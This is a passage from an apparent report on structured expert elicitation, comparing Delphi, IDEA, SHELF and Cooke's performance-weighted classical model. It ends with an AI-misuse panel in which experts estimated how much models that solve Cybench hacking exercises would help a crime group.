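| B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 10 to 40 |
| C | 15 | 25 | 45 | 50% | 9 to 57 |
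| D | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80% | 20 to 50 |
| E | 32 | 50 | 68 | 90% | 34 to 66 |
| Average | | 28 | | | 15 to 50 |

Expert C was only 50% confident, so both sides of C's range grow by a factor of 80/50, or 1.6. Expert E was more than 80% confident, so E's range shrinks slightly. The panel estimates that 28 of the 100 groups succeed, with a range of about 15 to 50.

The rescaling is approximate. If C's beliefs followed a bell curve, an 80% interval would be 1.9 times as wide as a 50% one, so multiplying by 1.6 leaves C's range too narrow. Hemming and Burgman's team accept this for simplicity, since the rescaled ranges are mainly meant to make the answers comparable in the discussion. Experts who think their new range is wrong can change it in the second round.

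The fourth step makes less sense for a single event, such as whether a particular group will succeed, because the expert would have to state a probability about a probability. In that case the organisers ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability.

In one group in the reef study, the average estimate of starfish density was 10.16 before the discussion and 0.32 afterwards. The true value was 0.14. One person's estimate was far above everyone else's and accounted for most of the first average. In the study's published comments, one participant says they entered 60 but meant 0.6. Some of IDEA's improvement therefore comes from catching slips, which is useful but doesn't require much expertise.

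### SHELF

In SHELF, the experts meet, usually for a day, and produce one probability distribution together. O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the method. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) sets out the steps and recommends about four to eight experts.

The experts first review a dossier of relevant evidence. Each then privately writes down a range so wide that a value outside it would be very surprising. Next, they give a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and then two quartiles, which together with the median divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. Expert B in the fraud example might write a range of 3 to 60, a median of 20, and quartiles of 13 and 29.

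The facilitator reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences. They will still disagree afterwards, so they have to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, rather than say what they now believe.

To keep the experts from bargaining over their medians, the facilitator can instead ask what probability the observer would give to fewer than 15 of the groups succeeding, to fewer than 30, and to more than 45. Suppose the panel settles on 25%, 60% and 20%. Software then fits a curve to these three judgements, with a median of roughly 25, and the experts check whether the curve's other implications seem reasonable.

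| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Written feedback only | Discussion between two private estimates | Facilitated meeting |
| Source of the final estimate | Median or mean of the last round | Mean of the second estimates | Agreement on an impartial observer's view |
| Result for the fraud question | 25 in 100 | 28 in 100, range 15 to 50 | A full distribution with a median near 25 |

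Delphi and IDEA give different results here only because one facilitator took the median and the other took the mean. In practice, the discussions would also differ.

SHELF depends most on the facilitator. The SHELF website suggests that an untrained person could do the job competently by following the documentation carefully, but O'Hagan writes that the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much the facilitator affects the group.

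### Biases and the steps meant to counter them

Experts are often overconfident, which means their ranges are too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, but as few as 65% did. Some of this may be because researchers tend to pick quantities with surprising values. But the participants in the reef study were predicting ordinary monitoring data, and their 80% ranges contained the truth only 69% of the time in the first round.

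Both IDEA and SHELF ask experts for the extremes before a best guess, so that they first consider how they could be wrong. A SHELF facilitator also asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. If they would believe it, the range is too narrow. Hemming and Burgman's team cite an experiment in which letting people state their own confidence reduced overconfidence. However, the reef participants used that format and were still overconfident.

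Starting with the extremes also reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number came up first. O'Hagan demonstrated anchoring in his training courses, with about 180 participants. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. A random half of each class saw the 8 million question first. On average, they gave higher probabilities for both questions than those who saw the 2 million question first.

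Telling a panel that "last year's estimate was 6%" would probably have the same effect, so IDEA's organisers try to hold back background data until the experts have made their first estimates. SHELF's organisers hand out the evidence at the start because they worry more about a different bias.

That bias is availability, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true of ordinary text, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. Experts on AI misuse have the same difficulty. They have all read about the espionage campaign that succeeded with Claude Code, but nobody has published a list of the campaigns that failed. A dossier that includes ordinary and unsuccessful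 cases should help, if someone has records of them.

The way organisers divide up the possibilities also affects the estimates. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how likely various reasons were for a car failing to start. One group saw seven categories of reasons, and the other saw three of these plus "all other problems". The second group gave higher probabilities to the three categories that both groups saw, so the problems grouped under "other" received too little weight, or the listed ones too much.

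O'Hagan found a similar pattern when he asked a class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. On average, people gave "less than 60" a probability of 7.7%. When he split this category into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two together received 10.4%. The sample was small, but a panel that sees phishing, false invoices and fake job offers listed separately will probably give fraud a higher total than a panel that sees only "fraud". For this reason, SHELF's guidance recommends medians and quartiles over ready-made categories. Rowe and Wright recommend checking that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 100%, which they often don't when there are many.

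Very small probabilities cause more trouble than any of these. O'Hagan also asked the class that predicted China's medals to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. If people can't distinguish a 5% risk from a much smaller one on a familiar road, their estimates of a one-in-a-million harm are unlikely to be reliable.

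Asking experts to estimate frequencies may help. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley in which students were overconfident about individual quiz answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right. The experiment involved ordinary probabilities, so it is weak evidence about tiny ones.

SHELF avoids the problem by having experts estimate quartiles, which people judge better, and calculating the extremes from a fitted curve. But for a catastrophe the extremes may matter most, and they depend on the choice of curve, about which the experts may have no opinion. An exponential and a lognormal distribution can both have a median of 1% and an upper quartile of 2%, but the value with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded is about 10% on the exponential and 24% on the lognormal.

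Group pressure affects any panel whose members learn what the others think. Junior people defer to senior ones, and a group trying to agree may become more certain than its evidence justifies. In one experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people only the group's average, some only the other members' reasons, and some no feedback at all. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes were more likely to be improvements, which suggests that knowing the majority's view can change people's forecasts without making them more accurate.

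Delphi protects against this with anonymity, and IDEA does so by keeping the second estimate private. In SHELF, the experts know who said what, so the facilitator has to draw out quiet members, restrain dominant ones and notice when the group is suspiciously certain. O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another panel member.

Finally, experts may gain from a particular answer. Biosecurity researchers can attract more funding if the threat looks large, while an AI company's employees may benefit if it looks small. SHELF facilitators ask about such interests and record them. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three experts to predict how well a new test for motor neurone disease would perform, and two of them had helped write the grant application for the trial.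 Those two were also among the people who knew the test best, and the best-informed experts often have a stake in the answer.

Declaring an interest doesn't stop it from influencing an expert's estimate. Organisers can recruit experts with opposing interests and publish each estimate with the expert's affiliation, but this removes the anonymity that protects experts from pressure. A biosecurity researcher who privately thinks the risk is low may not want colleagues to know. Hanea and colleagues describe it as an open question whether training experts to avoid their biases works at all.

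### How well the procedures have worked

Delphi has the longest record. Rowe and Wright found that it did better than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties.

These tallies are weaker evidence than they appear, because they count wins regardless of size. Of the 12 wins over simple averages, only five were clear, statistically significant improvements, and two of those may have used the same data. Many studies tested students on facts from almanacs, such as the diameter of Jupiter. One study that also included real forecasts found that Delphi did better than a meeting on the almanac questions but worse on the forecasts. According to *Delphi Critique*, an early evaluation, the usual form of the method fell short of professional standards for experiments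 and questionnaires. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods.

The reef study tested IDEA by comparing experts' estimates with later measurements. Of the 76 participants, 58 completed both rounds, in eight groups. The organisers could score 13 of the 14 questions. On their error measure, where zero is a perfect answer, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group's averaged estimates scored 0.032. After discussion, the typical group's score fell to 0.027. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from averaging, which requires no discussion.

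The groups' 80% ranges also became better calibrated, containing the truth 77% of the time instead of 69%, a gain of one question out of 13. Most people who revised their best guesses became more accurate overall (36 of 44), but when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time. No comparison group revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at clearer questions.

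The study also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and that peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. A group of all 58 people did no better than the average group of five to nine. Inviting a handful of people with varied backgrounds seems more sensible than searching for the leading authority or assembling a large group.

O'Hagan's case for SHELF rests more on principle. An average of five opinions may be an opinion that nobody holds, whereas SHELF's result at least represents the view of a well-defined imaginary observer. Discussion also lets the experts give more weight to better arguments, which a fixed formula can't do. He reports that his panels have always reached agreement on the observer's view, though easy agreement could also reflect group pressure.

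In one of O'Hagan's own cases, from 2014, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Four had privately given a probability of at least 25% to a rise of more than 4%, but the group then agreed that the observer would give it 20%. O'Hagan recalls that the group had reasons for the lower figure, but nobody wrote them down, and he concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the result was defensible.

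In a rare direct comparison, Williams and colleagues tested SHELF against a simple average and Cooke's method. Three experts answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then as a SHELF group. Cooke's method gave the most accurate central estimates, with a squared error of 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for the simple average. SHELF did best on two scores that reward a distribution for giving high probability to the true value. Its distributions were also the narrowest, which suggests that the experts had either learned from one another or become overconfident.

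A comparison with three experts and ten questions is too small to show which method is better, and this one didn't include Delphi or IDEA. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols reliably, and O'Hagan agrees that nobody can say which is most accurate. An evaluator can reasonably choose between them on practical grounds, such as whether the experts can meet and whether the result has to be a full probability distribution.

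### Splitting a question into parts

An organiser can ask experts for the fraud groups' success rate directly, or ask for the success rate at each step of the fraud and multiply the answers. Murray and colleagues use the second approach to estimate overall risk. Experts disagree about whether splitting a question into steps gives better answers, and Rowe and Wright described the debate as unresolved.

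Splitting a question into parts clearly helps when it allows data to replace opinion. The organisers of O'Hagan's panel calculated the total number of long-term illnesses in 2035 from the rate in 2012, the expected change in that rate and the future population. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the future population, so the experts had to estimate only the change in the rate.

Splitting a question into parts is less certain to help when every part is a matter of opinion. People may find narrow questions easier, but errors accumulate when the organiser multiplies the answers. With four independent errors of similar size, splitting improves the estimate only if the experts' error on each part is less than half their error on a direct answer, measured in orders of magnitude.

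Multiplying the estimates for each step can also give the wrong overall probability when every estimate is correct. Suppose a fraud has four steps: writing a convincing message, reaching someone who can pay, getting the payment approved, and moving the money before the bank stops it. Half the groups attempting it are experienced and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are beginners with a 30% chance. An expert asked about each step separately will correctly answer 60%, and multiplying the four answers gives 13%. The true success rate is 33%, because the experienced groups tend to pass all four steps. To avoid the error, the organiser has to ask at each step only about the groups that passed the earlier ones. The correct answers are then 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, which multiply to 33%, but few people could produce them by intuition.

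Critics of splitting a question into parts also argue that a formula omits factors such as the extra criminals an easy crime attracts and the defences companies add after a wave of fraud. An expert who answers the whole question directly can allow for these, at least roughly. If experts agree on every part but still disagree about the total, at least one of them must reject the formula, and their agreement on the parts hides that dispute.

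The main argument for estimating each factor separately is still that critics can check each one. If an expert gives only a final figure of "33%", nobody can tell whether they considered the banks' response. Separate estimates also show which step limits the criminals most, and so where a safeguard would do the most good.

Organisers can ask for the estimate both step by step and directly. Rowe and Wright suggest showing experts any inconsistencies in their probabilities and letting them resolve the conflict. If the fraud panel's probabilities for each step multiply to 13% but its direct estimate is 33%, the facilitator can ask what explains the gap, and someone may point out that beginners and experienced groups need separate estimates.

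## Testing experts with questions whose answers are known

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF try to improve how experts form their estimates, but none requires testing whether an expert's probabilities are any good. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that does. Experts answer the questions the organiser cares about, called target questions, and seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organiser does or soon will. The method gives more weight in the panel's estimate to experts who do well on the seed questions, which is called performance weighting.

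### From ten answers to a weight

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who is asked how many of 2,000 employees will click the link in a phishing exercise might answer 60, 150 and 400. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 60, a 50% chance that it is below 150, and a 95% chance that it is below 400.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The organiser measures how far the actual split is from this expected one by calculating the relative information:

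relative information = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

In this formula, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, p is the expected share, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the actual shares match the expected shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

The organiser then multiplies the relative information by 2N, where N is the number of seeds. If the expert is accurate and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This standard curve describes how large the statistic tends to get by chance. The expert's calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a statistic at least this large. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

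Suppose two experts answer ten seeds:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

For expert A, the calculation is 2 × 10 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 15.0. Six of the ten true answers fell outside A's 90% ranges, which would almost never happen to an accurate expert. Expert B's ranges missed two answers, one more than expected, but B's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a higher score would require fractions of an answer to fall in the bins.

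An expert could also get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model includes an information score. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one that treats every value in this interval as equally likely:

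information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the interval that the bin covers. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100, expert A's quantiles are 30, 40 and 50, and expert B's are 20, 40 and 60. A's range is half as wide as B's, and A's information score is roughly double, at 1.15 compared with 0.56. The organiser averages each expert's score over all the seeds.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the weight is zero. If both experts' information scores are the same on all ten seeds, the weights are:

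| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Expert B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 99.6% | 100% |

A's narrower ranges give A twice B's information score, but B's calibration score is about 460 times A's. Cooke (2022) reports in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. By design, experts therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

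With the cut-off, over a large number of seeds, experts can expect the highest score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so organisers often try every value and keep the one that gives the panel the best score on the seeds. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Some organisers set the cut-off low enough to include everyone, which Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, considers inconsistent with the theory but successful in practice.

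### Averaging distributions

The panel's estimate is the weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Many organisers average the quantiles instead, as IDEA does with its lower and upper bounds, but this can badly misrepresent the experts' views. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the bounds gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives a range that covers both opinions.

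Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared averaging experts' quantiles with averaging their distributions on 33 panels. When every expert had equal weight, the calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 panels with averaged quantiles and in only one with averaged distributions. An evaluator can get this better calibration by averaging distributions, without writing any seed questions.

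Averaging experts' probability distributions, rather than their medians, also improves single best guesses. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found a similar pattern across 570 predictions. The typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from averaging distributions, and performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Even 12% may be an overestimate, because the same seed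 questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

### How many experts pass

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels that had used the classical model by 2006, all run under contract to organisations that needed the answers. The panels had from 4 to 77 experts and from 5 to 55 seed questions. Later panels vary less and most often use ten seed questions. Their subjects include volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

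Most experts score badly when tested this way. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 panels had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a larger set of 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed, about three-quarters of 530 experts scored below 0.05. At most about 5% of accurate experts would score that low.

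These failures are serious because the test is lenient. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still score above 0.05 on about 70% of ten-seed tests. Cooke acknowledges that ten seeds can reveal only large differences between experts, and describes the number as a compromise to avoid overburdening them.

With so few seeds, the weights also depend heavily on luck. If one of the answers in expert B's third bin had fallen in the lowest bin instead, B's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the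 method in general but can't validate a particular set of weights.

Using more seed questions makes the weights more stable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models in 2026. The panels answered 85.85% of exam questions correctly with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. The gain was small, and human experts are unlikely to be willing to answer fifty seed questions.

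### Clemen's objection and the replies

Performance weights nearly always score well on the seed questions used to set them. In 53 of the 58 panels in Cooke's 2022 collection, they had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights. This matters less than whether they also do better on new questions.

Clemen (2008) asked this in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and also asked whether the model gives experts an incentive to be honest on each question. It doesn't always. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, gets a calibration score of 0.55. Deliberately giving one range that misses the answer would raise the score to 0.68. Cooke replies that rewarding honesty on single answers is a different goal from finding experts whose probabilities are accurate overall. In practice, few experts could exploit this weakness, because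 they would have to know how well they had done on the other seed questions.

To test the weights on new questions, Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least 9 panels about 21% of the time, so the test gave little reason to prefer them. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

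Cooke's main reply is that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. Both did equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses include more heads than tails, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. Likewise, if the analyst removes a head, the combined forecast of heads falls to 32%.

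The coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, but it shows a real bias, which is worst when there are few seeds. Cooke instead took the 13 panels with at least 16 usable seeds and split each set of seeds in half. He set weights using each half and tested them on the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Later researchers tried many splits of each panel's seeds. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) used every possible split in 62 panels, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 panels, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues added newer panels.

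| Test | Comparisons | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed removed at a time | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, seeds split in half | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds used to set weights | 33 | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% of seeds used to set weights | 49 | 42 (86%) |

The tests are not independent, since the last one includes the 33 panels from the one before, and Cooke took part in three of the five. The results also depend on how many seeds are used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% to 40% of them, performance weights did better in 19 or 20 of the 33 panels, which could easily be chance. They prefer 80% for good reasons, mainly that the weights are more stable and closer to those a real panel would use, but this leaves a typical panel with only two seeds for each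 test.

Performance weights can also win on the combined score while being less well calibrated. In the 49 panels, their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They won on the combined score because their distributions were much narrower. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights, while one who needs a narrower range has good reason to use performance weights.

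The benefit of performance weights also depends on having at least one good expert. When a panel's best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, the combined score was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, compared with 1.2 times for other panels. About a fifth of the panels that Colson and Cooke examined in 2018 had no expert who scored above 0.05.

### Does skill on seeds carry over?

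Critics have suggested that differences in experts' scores on the seed questions may be mostly noise, since an expert might have been tired, distracted or unlucky in the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If the real experts didn't differ in skill, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in about 2 of the 49 cases. This happened in 20, so some experts are consistently better than others, although the researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

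This is good evidence that skill persists from one seed question to another, but not that it carries over to the target question. Researchers can rarely check whether it does, because they usually ask experts about quantities that nobody will observe. The best they can do is choose seed questions that closely resemble the target. According to Colson and Cooke, general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice don't predict how well experts answer questions in their own field.

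In a study of the Great Lakes, the seed questions closely resembled the target questions. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species brought by ships had done to fishing and other activities. For the 13 seeds, they predicted figures such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006, which the government had not yet published. The targets included the same figures for 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought the species. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight.

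Evaluators of AI misuse also need to compare what happens with what would have happened if the offender had no model. The Great Lakes seed questions tested only predictions about what happens, and seed questions about AI would do the same unless they came from trials with a comparison group. A person could accurately predict how many frauds occur but be poor at judging how many would have occurred without AI.

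### Seeds for AI misuse

A good seed question should test the same kind of judgement as the target question, and experts shouldn't already know the answer or be able to look it up. Colson and Cooke suggest using forthcoming reports, unpublished data or unusual subgroups of existing data. The table applies this advice to AI misuse. In it, "leakage" means the risk that an expert already has the answer.

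| Possible seed | Factor it tests | Relevance | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the AI group that completes a task in an unpublished trial | Chance of success | High if the task and people resemble the target | Low if the trial's staff, funders and close colleagues stay off the panel |
| Difference between the AI group and the comparison group in the same trial | Uplift | High | Same as above |
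| AI-assisted frauds added to a named database next quarter | Number of crimes, but also reporting habits | Medium | Very low, unless an expert helps run the database |
| An unreleased model's score on a private set of hacking exercises | Capability | Low to medium | High for the developer's employees |
| Clicks in an organisation's next phishing exercise | One step of a fraud | High for that step | Low |
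| Share of 200 court files in which the offender had abandoned an earlier attempt | Persistence of offenders | Medium | Low if nobody has counted them before |

Unpublished trials are the most promising source of seeds because they measure uplift directly. Organisers could have used Active Site's trial for about six months, while its answers were fixed but not yet public. But such trials are rare, and they can't provide new seeds once they are published. Taking all ten seeds from the same trial would also be a problem, because anyone who overestimated the novices in general would probably miss most of the answers, and the chi-squared calculation would treat that one mistake as ten separate mistakes.

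Future incident counts are easier to get, and they can't leak beforehand because they don't exist yet. Experts can answer the seed questions and the target questions in one session, but the organiser has to wait three months to calculate the weights. The counts also depend on how many cases developers and journalists publish. An expert who knows when OpenAI usually releases its reports might predict a database's count accurately, but that knowledge doesn't help in estimating crime.

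Questions about scores on held-out tests, whose contents developers have kept private, are the easiest to collect, and an organiser could have dozens within a week. But they favour people who follow AI closely and can extrapolate from public scores. Using only these questions could give most of the weight to machine-learning researchers, even when the main uncertainty is how criminals behave.

Ideally, an organiser would use separate seed questions and weights for each factor in the risk model. But with four factors and ten seed questions for each, every expert would have to answer 40 seed questions before reaching the real ones. A single mixed set, with no more than two or three seed questions from each source, is more practical, although the weights then reflect general skill rather than skill on each factor.

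Seeds can also test how well experts judge small probabilities if there are many cases. An organiser could ask how many of the next million phishing messages reported to an email provider will lead to a confirmed theft. The answer might be a few hundred, so experts who can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 would do badly. No such seed exists for a biological attack, because there are far too few cases.

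### What AI-misuse panels have done so far

No published panel on AI misuse appears to have weighted its experts by Cooke's method. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises, but only as preparation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* checks whether experts who are far from the group's consensus also report more uncertainty. The paper notes that this check doesn't measure calibration against the truth, and it couldn't reveal an error that the whole panel shared. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to better risk models.

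The closest example is a survey by Parry and colleagues, who asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial before learning them. The researchers scored each person on 12 questions and reported the forecasts of the most accurate fifth (15 people) separately. Their median probability for a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

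Selecting the most accurate people therefore changed the estimate by less than a factor of two, and most of the disagreement remained. The middle half of the whole group gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the middle half of the top fifth still had a range of more than 70-fold. All 12 questions were about one trial, so they may be a poor measure of skill at predicting outbreaks, and there may also be nobody who has much of that skill.

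The work involved may be one reason organisers haven't gone further. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and finding good seed questions requires someone who knows the subject well. But many AI-misuse panels already spend weeks preparing questions and recruiting experts, so adding ten seed questions would be a modest amount of extra work. The experts' scores would be worth publishing even if the organiser then gave everyone equal weight.

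### Choosing forecasters by their Brier scores

Organisers can also select people by their accuracy on earlier, unrelated questions. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, picked its superforecasters this way from thousands of volunteers who had predicted world events. Colson and Cooke point out that this effectively gives 98% of the participants a weight of zero, so it relies on the same principle as the classical model.

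The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which can rank people differently from a calibration score. In an example from Cooke, two experts each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For each probability the first expert gives, it rains on exactly that share of days. When the second expert's forecast is below 50% it never rains, and when it is above 50% it always rains. The second expert is badly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.083, which is better than the perfectly calibrated first expert's 0.168 because lower is better.

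Cooke takes this as a reason not to weight experts by scores of this kind. That is reasonable if the organiser uses the probabilities as stated, because events to which the second expert gives a 45% chance never happen. But the second expert knows far more about the weather, and an organiser who noticed the pattern could correct the forecasts and get perfect predictions. The pattern would be hard to notice with only ten seed questions.

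Brier scores are particularly unhelpful for rare events. If none of 100 possible disasters happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0001, and one who gave each a 0.01% chance scores almost exactly zero. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but their answers to a few ordinary questions about elections would affect their ranking far more. The classical model isn't much better for rare events, because its three quantiles don't show how an expert spreads probability within the outermost 5% at either end.

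Someone's answers to hundreds of forecasting questions over several years are better evidence of skill than their answers to ten seed questions. But those forecasting questions were probably not about crime or laboratory work, and most fraud investigators and virologists have no such record. An organiser can invite both superforecasters and subject experts and give everyone the same seed questions. If the superforecasters do no better than the investigators on questions about fraud, their success at predicting elections is a weak reason to give their estimates more weight.

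## Expert panels on AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made the most developed attempt so far to turn a model's test scores into probabilities of harm. Developers already publish scores on hacking tests. If experts could estimate how much a model with a given score would help criminals, an evaluator could assess a new model without convening a new panel. SaferAI tried this in a small pilot in March 2025 and extended it to nine kinds of cybercrime that December.

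### The pilot

The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five exercises. For each, they asked experts to assume it was the hardest exercise a model could solve and to estimate how likely a crime group using that model to attack a large American company would be to succeed in creating malware (malicious software). The experts also had to assume that the group's phishing had already worked and that the group could use the model without restrictions. The researchers told them that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

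Of 20 people invited, nine took part in the two-hour online workshop and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two people who had misread the question, which left five sets of answers for the three hardest exercises. The experts worked in two groups, which separated colleagues from the same organisation. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. The table averages their revised estimates.

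| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. For the hardest exercise, the three people in Group A gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%, so none of the five answers was between 40% and 65%. The average was 58%, but it would have been about 51% with two people from Group A and three from Group B.

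Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups' private estimates already differed on the second exercise, after only one five-minute discussion, so some of the gap may come from who was in each group.

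The question was also too vague. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. One expert's estimate for the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

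### Nine risk models

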